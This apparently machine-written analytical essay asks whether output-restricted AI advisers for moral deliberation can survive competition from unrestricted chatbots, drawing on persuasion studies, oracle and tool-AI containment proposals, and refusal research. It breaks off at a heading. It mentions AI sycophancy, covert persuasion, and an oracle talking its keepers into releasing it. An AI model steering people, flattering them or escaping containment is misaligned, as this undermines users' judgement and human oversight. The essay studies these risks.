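# Whether restricted AI advisers survive competition from unrestricted ones

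## What is a restricted AI adviser, and what would count as its survival?

A restricted AI adviser is an AI system that gives advice under a deliberate limit on its output, although it could say more. This output restriction may govern the length, content or form of its answers. For example, the adviser might have to answer only in numbers or avoid giving verdicts. An unrestricted adviser is free to argue, recommend and converse at length, as today's general-purpose chatbots do. It still counts as unrestricted if it refuses plainly harmful requests.

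Proposals to restrict advisers in this way concern moral reflection, in which people work out, alone or together, what they ought to value or do before they act. The restrictions are meant to let people use a very capable machine and still reach the conclusion themselves. But anyone who finds a restricted adviser unhelpful can ask a different one, so the proposals depend on whether restricted advisers would survive alongside less restricted ones.

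Suppose a government convenes an assembly of 100 members to deliberate on whether a harm to people living 500 years from now should count as much as the same harm to people alive today. The assembly's official AI adviser is restricted, but every member also has an unrestricted one on their phone.

Suppose the official adviser may state facts but give no verdicts. It might answer: "At a discount rate of 1% a year, a death 500 years from now counts for about 1/145 of a death today. At 3% it counts for about 1/2,600,000. At 0% the two count the same." (A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces the weight given to future harms and benefits.) The adviser on the phone might answer: "Yes, it should. When someone is born matters no more than where. People usually defend discounting by saying that our descendants may be richer, or may not exist, but you can allow for wealth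 and probability separately. You told me last week that you worry about what your grandchildren will inherit, and this is the same worry carried further. Shall I draft a motion?"

Most people would probably find the second answer more useful, because it takes a side, deals with an objection and connects the issue to something the member cares about. She can check the first answer on a calculator, but has no comparable way to check whether the second leaves out the best argument for the other side or partly results from sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

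### Why anyone would want the restriction

A very persuasive adviser could steer a person's moral conclusions without the person noticing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a 9-point scale and then discuss them with a chatbot. For half of the acts, the researchers had covertly instructed the chatbot to talk high ratings down and low ratings up. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that came up only alongside neutral small talk did not change significantly. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but the researchers report that further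 analyses ruled out this explanation. Their claim that participants were unaware of the influence is weaker, because they inferred it from the fact that people rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that reasons from a machine might work so well because people take the machine for an unbiased, "ethically literate" thinker and so see its influence as objectivity. Developers cannot easily remove the danger without making assistants less helpful, because, as Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, the natural conversation and personalisation that make assistants helpful also expose people to inappropriate influence.

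### From oracles and tools to the long reflection

Researchers first proposed confining AI to answers as a way of containing it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), analysed the "oracle AI", a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put forward the idea of "tool AI" in a critique of an organisation working on AI risk, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to follow it, adjust the settings or ignore it. An agent, in his account, calculates which action would maximise some parameter and then executes that action. A tool does the same calculation and then shows it to the user. Karnofsky thought this made tools safer than oracles, which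 people pictured as agents in a box with aims of their own, whereas a tool has no aims and hence no reason to trick anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, classed the tool as one more oracle, a kind that makes plans. (Gwern Branwen's later essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition would turn tools into agents in any case.)

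Both ideas restrict the system's actions but not its speech. A chatbot that takes no action but argues brilliantly for one side of a moral question fits the definition of an oracle, and it is also an unrestricted adviser.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) addressed this gap in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They observed that even a perfectly contained oracle affects the world through its answers, and that a clever enough one might talk its keepers into releasing it. As a worst case, they assumed that the system wants to escape and that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually get it out. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". If the designers want it to express more, they estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

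Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "counterfactual oracle", changes the system's incentive rather than capping the length of its answers. The system earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic checker later compares that answer with what happened, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader. This suits a question about a share price in three months but not the assembly's question, because no later event will reveal how much a death 500 years from now ought to count.

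The moral side of the proposal comes from philosophers. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, William MacAskill of Oxford described a "long reflection". He imagined a humanity that had cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing and then put off settling the stars while perhaps 10 billion people spent 10,000 years debating what is of value. The best-known statement of the idea is in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage reproduced in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord wrote that once humanity has secured its future, it can take its time to reflect on what it truly desires. He guessed that centuries might be enough, and he asked only for confidence in the broad direction before each irreversible step, not for a complete answer. MacAskill has since widened the idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026),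 where he treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", his name for a halfway stage from which a society can be expected to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has written about a further worry, that rivalry might not leave people time to deliberate.

If humanity reflects on this scale, it will presumably want help. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* recommends developing highly truthful AI and personal assistants, and automating philosophical progress, for this purpose. But an AI that can advance philosophy could also sway a philosophical debate, and a restricted adviser is an attempt to get the help without being swayed. Forbidding the AI to argue makes little sense on the view that Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective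 AIs*, which is that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, once those AIs are aligned and well tested.

### The main output restrictions

The tightest restriction limits the adviser's answer to a few bits, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice. To the assembly's question the adviser might answer "no", or give a number such as 0.7 for the weight of a future death. An adviser under this rule cannot persuade by argument. But one bit is the entire verdict on a yes-or-no question, and members who revere the adviser may simply adopt it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned of a related problem with questions where the oracle can make an outcome likely merely by naming it. In a simulation of their counterfactual oracle, they gave 26 fictional companies profits that depended partly on the published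 forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with no forecast earned 7.8 once the oracle had predicted 6. An official "no" could similarly fulfil itself in the assembly, so a limit on bits needs a second rule about which questions members may ask.

Small answers also add up. Two oracles that each give 5 bits can together pick out one of 1,024 messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke caution that answers that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination. If each of the assembly's 100 members asks ten yes-or-no questions, the adviser sends the assembly 1,000 bits in total.

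A looser version of this restriction caps the length of replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters in text conversations about British policy issues. The AI, whose replies averaged 294 words in the first study, shifted people's attitudes by about 4 percentage points more than debaters whom the researchers had coached. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to roughly 51 words a message and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. But those debaters shifted attitudes by nearly 10 points, so the capped AI kept about 70% of its persuasive effect with about a sixth of the words. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, which no one would tell an official adviser, and they slowed its replies as well as shortening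 them, so the result does not isolate the effect of length. It does suggest that limiting replies to conversational length is a weak safeguard, and that a restriction would have to be much stricter to stop an adviser from steering people.

Under a rule of facts without verdicts, the adviser may describe the world and the arguments people have made, but may not say which conclusion is right. The answer about discount rates follows this rule. Such an adviser can still steer the members by choosing which facts and arguments to mention. Without breaking the rule, it could make discounting look monstrous by telling them that a 3% rate shrinks a future death to one 2.6-millionth of a present one, or make equal treatment look monstrous by telling them that at a rate of zero the unborn might outnumber the living so heavily that present needs hardly register. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* recounts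 Armstrong's similar objection to tool AI, that the summary a tool displays may omit the drawback that matters most to people or present a suggestion in its most attractive light.

A stricter rule allows only independently checkable claims, which a person can verify without trusting the adviser. The adviser could do the arithmetic of discounting, but it could not simply state that most economists favour a low rate, though it might be allowed to if it supplied a survey that members could read for themselves. This rule deals with false claims but does little to stop the adviser from misleading people with a selection of true ones. It also excludes moral verdicts almost by definition. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that people who make moral mistakes get no empirical feedback and can discover those mistakes only through more moral reflection.

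Finally, an adviser may be allowed only to ask questions. It might ask, "Would you accept that your own life counted for less because the people deciding lived 500 years before you?" The member is left to answer, but the question is a leading one.

Each of these rules imposes a restriction cost, meaning what a user loses, or believes they lose, by taking restricted instead of unrestricted advice. It depends on what the user wants. Under the checkable-claims rule, a member who needs the discounting calculations loses almost nothing, but one who wants the strongest objection to her own view loses most of what she wanted.

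### Three tests of survival

An adviser can stay in service for decades and still fail at its job, so survival needs more than one test. The first is use, meaning that people still consult the adviser. The second is strictness, meaning that the restriction still binds. The third is influence, meaning that the adviser's facts, figures or questions still affect what members decide and the reasons they give. Influence can't be measured by whether members adopt the adviser's verdict, because under most of these rules it gives none.

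Suppose the assembly's rules require every member to consult the official adviser before a vote. All 100 do, and the adviser gives them only figures. Then 80 of them ask their phones what the figures imply, and the final resolution follows the answers they get. The official adviser passes the tests of use and strictness but fails the test of influence. In a second case, members complain about the dry answers, so the operator adds a sentence of context, some months later a list of considerations, and eventually a note on which considerations matter most. Everyone consults the adviser and it shapes the vote, but it is no longer restricted. In a third case, only six members still consult the adviser, but they are the drafting committee, and they use its figures to set the options on the ballot. The adviser then does badly on use and well on the other two tests.

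Usage figures are the easiest to collect, but they can be very misleading. A restricted adviser survives in the sense its supporters care about only if people use it, they heed it, and it still doesn't give verdicts. An adviser that nobody heeds protects no one's judgement, and once it gives verdicts it is no longer what its supporters proposed.

The phones in the first version are an example of leakage, in which people who are supposed to rely on a restricted adviser use an unrestricted one on the side. The operator's additions in the second are an example of loosening, in which a restriction gradually weakens while the product or institution keeps its name. Leakage is hard to see from outside, and even a little may have a large effect. If ten members bring arguments from their phones into the debate, the other ninety hear them from colleagues and have no reason to discount them as machine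 advice. Loosening leaves a public record, but each step is small and usually made in response to a reasonable complaint. Leakage can also cause loosening, since an operator who sees members turning to their phones has a motive to let the official adviser say a little more.

### What can stand in for a trial

Nobody has tried a restricted adviser for moral reflection at scale, so the evidence has to come from people and institutions that faced the disadvantages of a restriction in other settings: users of assistants that withhold answers, organisations that use instruments to produce a score but have staff make the decision, states weighing limits that rivals might ignore, developers whose competitors dropped a safeguard, and professions in which the law controls who may give advice. Most of those restrictions are meant to prevent injury, liability or misuse, and hardly any are meant to protect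 a person's freedom to reach a moral conclusion unaided. Experiments on persuasion are closer to the subject, but they are short. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied had a median length of 14 minutes, whereas an assembly might sit for a year and the reflection Ord describes might last for centuries.

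## Why might competition favour the unrestricted adviser?

An assembly member has an obvious reason to use an unrestricted adviser on her phone if it gives her a fuller answer. It is harder to say whether enough people would do this to drive restricted advisers out. Most of the existing argument is about a related competition, between AI systems that only give information and those that also act. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues in detail that the systems that act will win.

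### The tool-to-agent argument

Branwen's first argument is economic. If a person has to approve whatever a machine proposes, the person limits how fast the system can work. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which holds that speeding up one step of a process helps only as far as the other steps allow. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a high-frequency trading system, the firm can at most double its speed, however good its algorithm becomes. A rival that removes the overseer avoids this limit. Overseers can also add errors. In "advanced chess", where teams of humans and computers play each other, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007, by Branwen's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip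 of the mouse.

The argument also assumes that customers want results and accept advice only as a substitute. Drivers, for example, want good directions only because they want to arrive. A system that delivers the result should therefore displace one that only describes how to get it.

Branwen then argues that agents will be better than tools even at supplying information. A system that has learned to choose actions can also choose which data to study, how long to work on a hard question and which experiment to run next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

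Branwen's last step is a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always answer without acting. Where acting helps, the agent does better. The proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting does not help. If the whole argument is right, a world that relies on tools is unstable, because people who switch to agents gain speed and quality. Branwen grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to switch will continue.

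Armstrong's shorter version of the argument, the blog post *Tools want to become agents*, does not depend on a market. Suppose the people in charge of a tool ask it for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may well be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might not do this openly. It might instead have people consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which has much the same effect.

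One reader of the post objected that a tool instructed to do a finite job and stop has no reason to turn itself into something that never stops. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan can still involve making that change. Another reader expected future tools to descend from earlier ones that had shown no such tendency. A third asked how anyone would stop people from giving a tool more agency one step at a time, when every step looks sensible on its own. That worry describes loosening fairly well, and it applies even if the machine isn't cunning.

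### Which premises carry over to advice

Restricted and unrestricted advisers both only advise, so neither is an agent in the plainest sense. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four features that make a system more of an agent: it works out for itself how to reach a goal, affects the world without a human in between, pursues a measurable objective, and plans over long periods. Branwen's tools and agents differ mainly in the second feature. Both advisers affect the world only through a human, and they could be the same in the other three features, so the tool-to-agent argument as a whole doesn't apply to them.

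The short proof applies here almost unchanged. An unrestricted adviser can give bare figures on request, but the official adviser cannot give arguments, so on any single question the unrestricted adviser offers at least as much. But the proof leaves out the value of a restriction that nobody can lift on request. If every member's adviser gives only figures, members can assume that the arguments they hear from colleagues are the colleagues' own. No member can secure that by asking only her own adviser to keep to figures. The proof also assumes that people either make good use of extra output or ignore it, but the lending experiments described below suggest that they sometimes do neither.

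The premise about human delay applies poorly to the assembly. Suppose a member spends ten hours on the discounting question, two gathering figures and eight thinking. A restricted adviser that supplied the figures instantly would cut this to eight hours. An unrestricted adviser that also did the reasoning might cut it to one. A trading firm would have to choose the unrestricted adviser, but the assembly met so that its members could do that thinking themselves. The premise does apply when someone is in a hurry, such as a member with forty other votes to prepare for or a faction that wants its motion ready before its opponents have theirs.

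Most of the premise about intelligence also fails, because an output restriction limits what the adviser may say, not how it is trained or how it reasons privately. Developers could train the system as an agent, let it search and reason for hours, and then release a single number. The unrestricted adviser still has a smaller advantage in conversation, because it can ask the member what she means and adapt to her reply, which an adviser limited to figures can't do.

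I think the analogy is least certain in its premise about what customers want. Everyone who asks for a route wants to arrive, but some people with a moral question want to work it out, while others want a position they can defend at tomorrow's meeting. A chess team that relied too heavily on its human could also see that it was losing, whereas moral mistakes, as MacAskill observed, bring no such feedback. Competition therefore rewards moral advisers for whatever brings people back, and can't directly reward them for good conclusions.

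Branwen's essay also lists a dissent, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents. A specialised system can be cheaper, faster or easier to certify than a general one, and someone who needs only what it does has little reason to pay for more, just as people still use the calculator on phones that could run a spreadsheet. Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposed system that would explain and predict but not act, depends on a similar hope that a more limited system can compete.

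How much this helps a restricted adviser depends on why the adviser is narrow. A calculator is narrow because its makers built nothing else, so it is small and quick. A restricted adviser may be a large general model with an added prohibition, in which case it costs as much to run as its rival. Drexler's reply applies only where the narrowness itself gives users something they value, such as a faster decision or an answer they can check.

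### A model of selection

A small model shows how much a modest disadvantage could matter. Suppose restricted advisers start with 90% of all use, and the use of unrestricted ones grows 10% faster each period. The ratio of unrestricted to restricted use starts at 1 to 9 and rises by a tenth every period, so after t periods the restricted share is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 1.1^t).

This gives the restricted advisers a share of about 78% after 10 periods, 45% after 25 and 7% after 50. The decline starts slowly, so an operator who checked after 10 periods would still see them with a large lead, although they would lose their majority only 13 periods later.

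The outcome changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | After 10 periods | After 25 periods | After 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted use grows 10% faster | 78% | 45% | 7% |
| Switching costs cut the gap to 5% | 85% | 73% | 44% |
| A fifth of all use never switches | 78% | 51% | 25% |
| No gap | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The restricted advisers keep their 90% share indefinitely if there is no gap, but they lose it if any gap lasts. A bigger head start helps surprisingly little. Starting from 99% instead of 90% postpones the loss of their majority from period 23 to period 48, whereas shrinking the gap from 10% to 1% postpones it to period 221.

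Switching costs slow the restricted adviser's decline, but stop it only if they outweigh the gain from switching for every user. They also retain existing users better than new ones, since a newly appointed member has no habits to break. In the assembly they would be close to zero, because every member already has access to the other adviser.

Users who never switch keep restricted advisers' share of use from falling below a minimum, which is 20% in the table's third row. Whether that is enough depends on whether those users include people with influence, such as the drafting committee.

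The model doesn't specify how long a period is. If a period is a month, a 10% gap ends the majority in under two years. If it is a year, a gap of only 1% does so in a little over two centuries, and one of 0.1% in about 2,200 years. Ord guessed that the long reflection might take centuries, and MacAskill imagined 10,000 years. Over that long, a disadvantage too small for anyone to notice could end the majority. The assumption that the gap stays the same for so long is weak, because people might come to regret what unrestricted advisers had talked them into and return to restricted ones.

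The model also measures only how much each adviser is used, and it holds the restriction fixed. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a real operator could keep its share of use by loosening or dropping the restriction.

### What checkable answers cost in accuracy

The size of the gap depends largely on the restriction cost. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured one part of it, the accuracy a model loses when it has to make its answers easy to check. The researchers trained a language model on grade-school mathematics. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it scored well but its working became hard to follow, and people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller "verifier" model. In one role the larger model had to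 write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in another, wrong solutions that would fool it. The verifier learned from both. The larger model's correct solutions ended up as readable as those it had written at the outset, but it solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correctness.

This loss is known as the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points in the 2024 work, 60% accuracy against 80%. A gap that large would seriously handicap any adviser, but it seems to come mainly from making one model solve and explain at the same time. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite each solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were right.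 A model they trained by a method close to the 2024 one got 22.3%. They suspect that the older method also suffered because it left no room to reason before writing the proof. They used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Experiments on output formats point the same way. A format restricts an answer's form but not its content, so it is only a rough proxy for the rules an assembly might adopt. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on questions in mathematics, science and logic. The models answered either freely or in one of four required formats, such as JSON, a layout that software can read. Among the six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the format significantly changed accuracy in 76 of 144 comparisons and lowered it in 72 of those. Most of the loss came from the instruction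 to use the format, and software that blocked invalid output added little. Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy from the instruction alone. The weaker models recovered most of their loss if they could reason freely first and format the answer afterwards.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) attributes the difference to spare capacity. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% when it reasoned freely and 88.7% in JSON. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its longer answers were cut off at the length limit. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a limit high enough to avoid this. Stronger models also lost accuracy when the problems were hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from an elite contest. When Haiku and GPT-4o-mini reasoned first and formatted their answers afterwards,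 they recovered 80% to 87% of the loss.

The two papers disagree about Haiku, which lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests. Much of the difference may come from Fan's elaborate template, which asked for the problem's known values, the approach and a verification of every step. Comparisons of legibility are even less reliable. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), some researchers define legibility by whether a weak model can catch bad answers and others by whether a person can follow the reasoning.

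One of Fan's results shows how a badly designed limit could make an adviser much less accurate. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard problems when it could write out its reasoning, but only 10% when Fan forced it to send its answer straight to another program, in which case it wrote no visible reasoning. An assembly that wanted one-number answers should therefore limit what members see, not the adviser's private reasoning.

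If developers do that, a restricted adviser's figures need not be much less accurate than its rival's. The remaining disadvantage is that the rule makes the adviser leave out things users want, as when a member wants an argument and gets a table of discount rates. None of these scores would measure that loss, because a correct answer to a mathematics problem contains everything the user asked for.

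### When less output leads to better decisions

The restriction cost can also be negative, meaning that people decide better when the AI tells them less. The clearest evidence comes from lending. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) models a decision-maker who combines her own impression of a case with an AI's score but weighs the two badly. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with the full score than with a summary of it, but someone who weighs badly can. If she trusts her own impression too much, she will dismiss a score of 55 out of 100 that should have decided the case. If the AI tells her only that the score is above 50, she can't distinguish 55 from 95, so she gives the weak signal more weight. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, under fairly mild conditions, a good cutoff is the score at which someone relying only on the AI would change her decision.

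They tested this on 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years in the job. Each judged 50 real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. They were right about 68% of the time with no AI and about 70% with the full score. When told only whether the score was above 50, they were right 74% of the time and decided about 7% faster than with the full score. Cutoffs of 30 or 70 did no better than having no AI, so withholding the exact score helped only when the designers chose the right cutoff.

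The short signal improved the specialists' decisions by getting them to defer to the AI more often. This helped because they knew nothing about the applicants that the AI did not know, and anyone who always followed the score would have been right 82% of the time. A restriction on a moral adviser is meant to make people defer less, so the result is less encouraging for restricted advisers than it first appears. Members of the assembly might likewise defer more to a bare "above the line" than to a full answer whose weaknesses they could see.

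The benefit also depends on the task. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true, with help from an AI's estimate. When humans made every decision, showing them the exact estimate worked best. The researchers note that these fact-checkers, unlike the loan specialists, had useful knowledge of their own. Yet a "stoplight" with only three signals, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", did about as well, with no statistically significant difference, so most of the extra detail in the exact estimate helped people very little.

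Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that if a frontier model of mid-2026 replaced the older one in their experiment, even the best division of labour between humans and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. Branwen's point about the human in the loop would then apply again to questions with known answers. In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) proves that careful presentation does least to correct a biased reasoner in the decisions where information is most valuable to an ideal one. This limits how much designers can hope for from coarse signals in general.

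Broad advice can have a different benefit when people later have to manage without the adviser. *Algorithmic Advice* (Sinchaisri, 2026) reports two experiments with a driving game in which players decide where to charge an electric car and by how much. Tips were either precise, naming an amount such as 35%, or broad, giving a rule such as charging just enough for this stretch of road and the next. In the first experiment, 102 players received tips in three of seven rounds, and those given precise tips scored better during those rounds. Once the tips stopped, 76% of the players who had received broad tips stayed with the best strategy, compared with 55% of those who had received precise ones. The players who had received broad tips also had better final scores, but that difference was not conclusive.

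In a second experiment with 400 players, those who had received broad tips did better on a new map that shared the structure of the old one. They did neither better nor worse on a very different map.

Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's model in *Precise or Broad?* predicts this pattern. Precise advice is easier to follow, but broad advice makes each unit of effort more productive, which encourages people to put in more effort. With the paper's illustrative values, a player picks the best action 50.5% of the time with precise advice and 48% with broad. Afterwards, in a setting halfway between identical and wholly unfamiliar, the order reverses, with about 34% for precise advice and 37% for broad. Precise advice stays ahead if the new setting is almost the same as the old one, because players can repeat what it told them. Nothing carries over from either kind of advice to a wholly new setting.

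For moral reflection this supports a rule against verdicts, since a verdict resembles the precise tip and a principle that members must apply for themselves resembles the broad one. It doesn't support a rule against reasons. When the researchers added a one-sentence explanation to the precise tips, the advantage of broad tips disappeared. An unrestricted adviser can give a verdict and explain it, and on this evidence its users might learn just as much. (A one-sentence explanation of charging times is, admittedly, a long way from a persuasive case about future generations.)

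How often an adviser speaks may also affect how well people do once the advice stops. In a pilot of another game, 60 students chose where to park a food truck, and Sinchaisri compared giving them tips 10% of the time with giving them tips 90% of the time. After the tips ended, players who had received few earned an average of 14.1 a round, compared with 11.1 for those who had received many.

### Real cost and perceived cost

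People choose an adviser by what they think it does for them, which they can misjudge, and they do not always see restriction as a loss. At the end of their experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the loan specialists which kind of help they wanted. Sixty-nine chose the full score, 45 a simple above-or-below signal and 35 no AI. More than half therefore preferred less information than the AI could give them, and those who chose the simple signal were willing to give up 3.8 of the 10 cents they could earn on each case to have it.

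But many of them chose badly. Among the specialists who had scored best with a simple signal, half asked for the full score, and only 31% asked for a simple signal. Each specialist made only ten decisions per condition, and there were three simple signals to one full score, so some of this group had probably just been lucky with a simple signal. Many specialists also wanted the threshold set above 50, which is harder to justify because a threshold of 70 had produced the lowest accuracy of any condition.

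In the selection model, the gap in growth between the two advisers depends on how much less useful people believe the restricted one is. If the two are equally useful but this belief makes unrestricted use grow 10% faster, the restricted share still falls to 7% after 50 periods. Users' dislike of refusals could have this effect even when they lose nothing by being refused.

A restriction also disadvantages the user immediately, while any benefit comes later. In the driving game, anyone comparing the two kinds of tip while they were still available would have picked the precise ones. Sinchaisri remarks that most organisations would have ended the experiment at that point and concluded that precise advice was working.

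## Do individual users stay with an adviser that withholds answers?

If the selection model is right, even a small preference for unrestricted advisers would eventually displace restricted ones, as long as the preference lasts. The best test for such a preference would be to give people both kinds of adviser for several months and record which one they open. Researchers have mostly used easier methods. Some asked people to rate an answer, some asked whether they would use the system again, and a few recorded what people did next. These measures can give different results. A member of the assembly might rate the official adviser poorly after every session and say she would rather not use it again, but still open it each morning because she needs the figures.

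Much of this research is also about refusals, where the user gets nothing. A restricted adviser usually gives something, such as the discounting figures without a verdict. People therefore probably dislike a useful but narrow answer less than they dislike a refusal, unless the verdict was all they wanted.

### Refusals and wrong answers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with an AI's response. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals, and the rest were a mix of correct and false answers. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response on a five-point scale. False answers scored about three-quarters of a point below correct ones. Refusals scored far lower than either, averaging about 1.2 when they came without an explanation. Participants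 also rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, so on average they were more satisfied with an answer they had some reason to doubt than with no answer.

A brief explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 among people who received two refusals. Among those who received four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. This is discouraging for an adviser that gives no verdicts, because it would refuse every time a member asked for one. Members might also find its explanation harder to accept, because it would have to say that it could answer but was not allowed to, while the refusals in the experiment cited a lack of good information.

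Refusals had much less effect on people's opinion of the system as a whole. At the end they rated it on 13 items, including whether they intended to use it in future, and the average ratings did not differ significantly between systems that never refused and systems that refused 11% or 22% of the time. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the refusing systems about 0.4 points lower. So most people can dislike a refusal without thinking less of the system. But each participant saw only one system, typically for about 17 minutes, and had no rival to compare it with.

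Participants did not rate the remaining answers of the system that refused some questions as more accurate than those of a system that answered everything. This experiment therefore gives operators no reason to expect that members will trust the official adviser's figures more because it declines to give verdicts.

Users prefer a partial answer to a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people took on roles with harmless or harmful motives and rated a chatbot's responses to matching requests. They rated flat refusals lowest. "Partial compliance", which gives general information on the topic without the specifics, reduced positive ratings, such as satisfaction and stated willingness to use the system again, less than half as much as a flat refusal did. People still preferred a full answer, whatever their motive.

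A restricted adviser's narrow answers differ from partial compliance. The researchers made the partial-compliance responses vague and removed any sign that the chatbot was holding something back, whereas a restricted adviser gives precise figures and everyone knows about the restriction. Its answers are probably closer to two other responses in the experiment, in which the chatbot openly declined and then either explained why or offered related information. People rated these above a flat refusal but below partial compliance. The official adviser could copy partial compliance, the best-received style, only by hiding its restriction, and then members would not know that it was leaving the judgement to them.

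More encouragingly, Zheng and colleagues found that ratings depended most on whether the response matched what the user expected, and hardly at all on the user's motive. Part of the penalty for withholding an answer may therefore arise because users don't expect restrictions in a product that looks as if it will discuss anything. The study did not test an adviser whose limits users knew in advance.

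### What people do after a refusal

Refusals do very badly on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites Stefan Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes, in which a model's win rate fell from 36% to 8% when it refused on ethical grounds. These votes are closer to real choices than ratings are, because users can see the rival answer. But voting for a model doesn't commit anyone to using it, and the analysis did not adjust for differences between the requests that models refuse and those they answer.

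Kireyev's own study measured behaviour and dealt with that problem. A chatbot's responses are partly random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil an almost identical one in another. Kireyev used this variation in logs of real conversations to estimate how much a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message. Of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data for a precise estimate, seven showed that chance falling by about 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect.

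The adjustment made a large difference in some cases. Users of Koala, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Once Kireyev adjusted for the content of the requests, the gap was only about 3 points, which could have been due to chance. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the chatbot does, so simple comparisons like the one from Chatbot Arena may exaggerate how much refusals put people off.

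The same model could also lose more users in one group than in another. The loss from a refusal by GPT-4o was 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 points among conversations that Kireyev had selected for risky content. The loss from withholding an answer is therefore unlikely to be the same for every group, and members of an assembly might differ from both of these.

Some users who stayed were trying to get round the refusal. In one group of GPT-3.5-turbo users, a refusal if anything made another message more likely, though the estimate was very uncertain. When these users wrote again after a refusal, 78% of their messages repeated the request or pressed it harder. The assembly's usage figures could likewise look healthy because members kept rewording their questions to get a verdict from the official adviser, so high use would not show that they accepted its strictness.

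A missing message is also weak evidence that someone has switched. The user may have opened another chatbot, given up on the question or taken a break. Kireyev mentions an older study of a banking chatbot that comes closer to measuring departures. About 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. These figures cover only the people who left, so they would look the same even if most customers carried on after a failure.

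### The appeal of agreement

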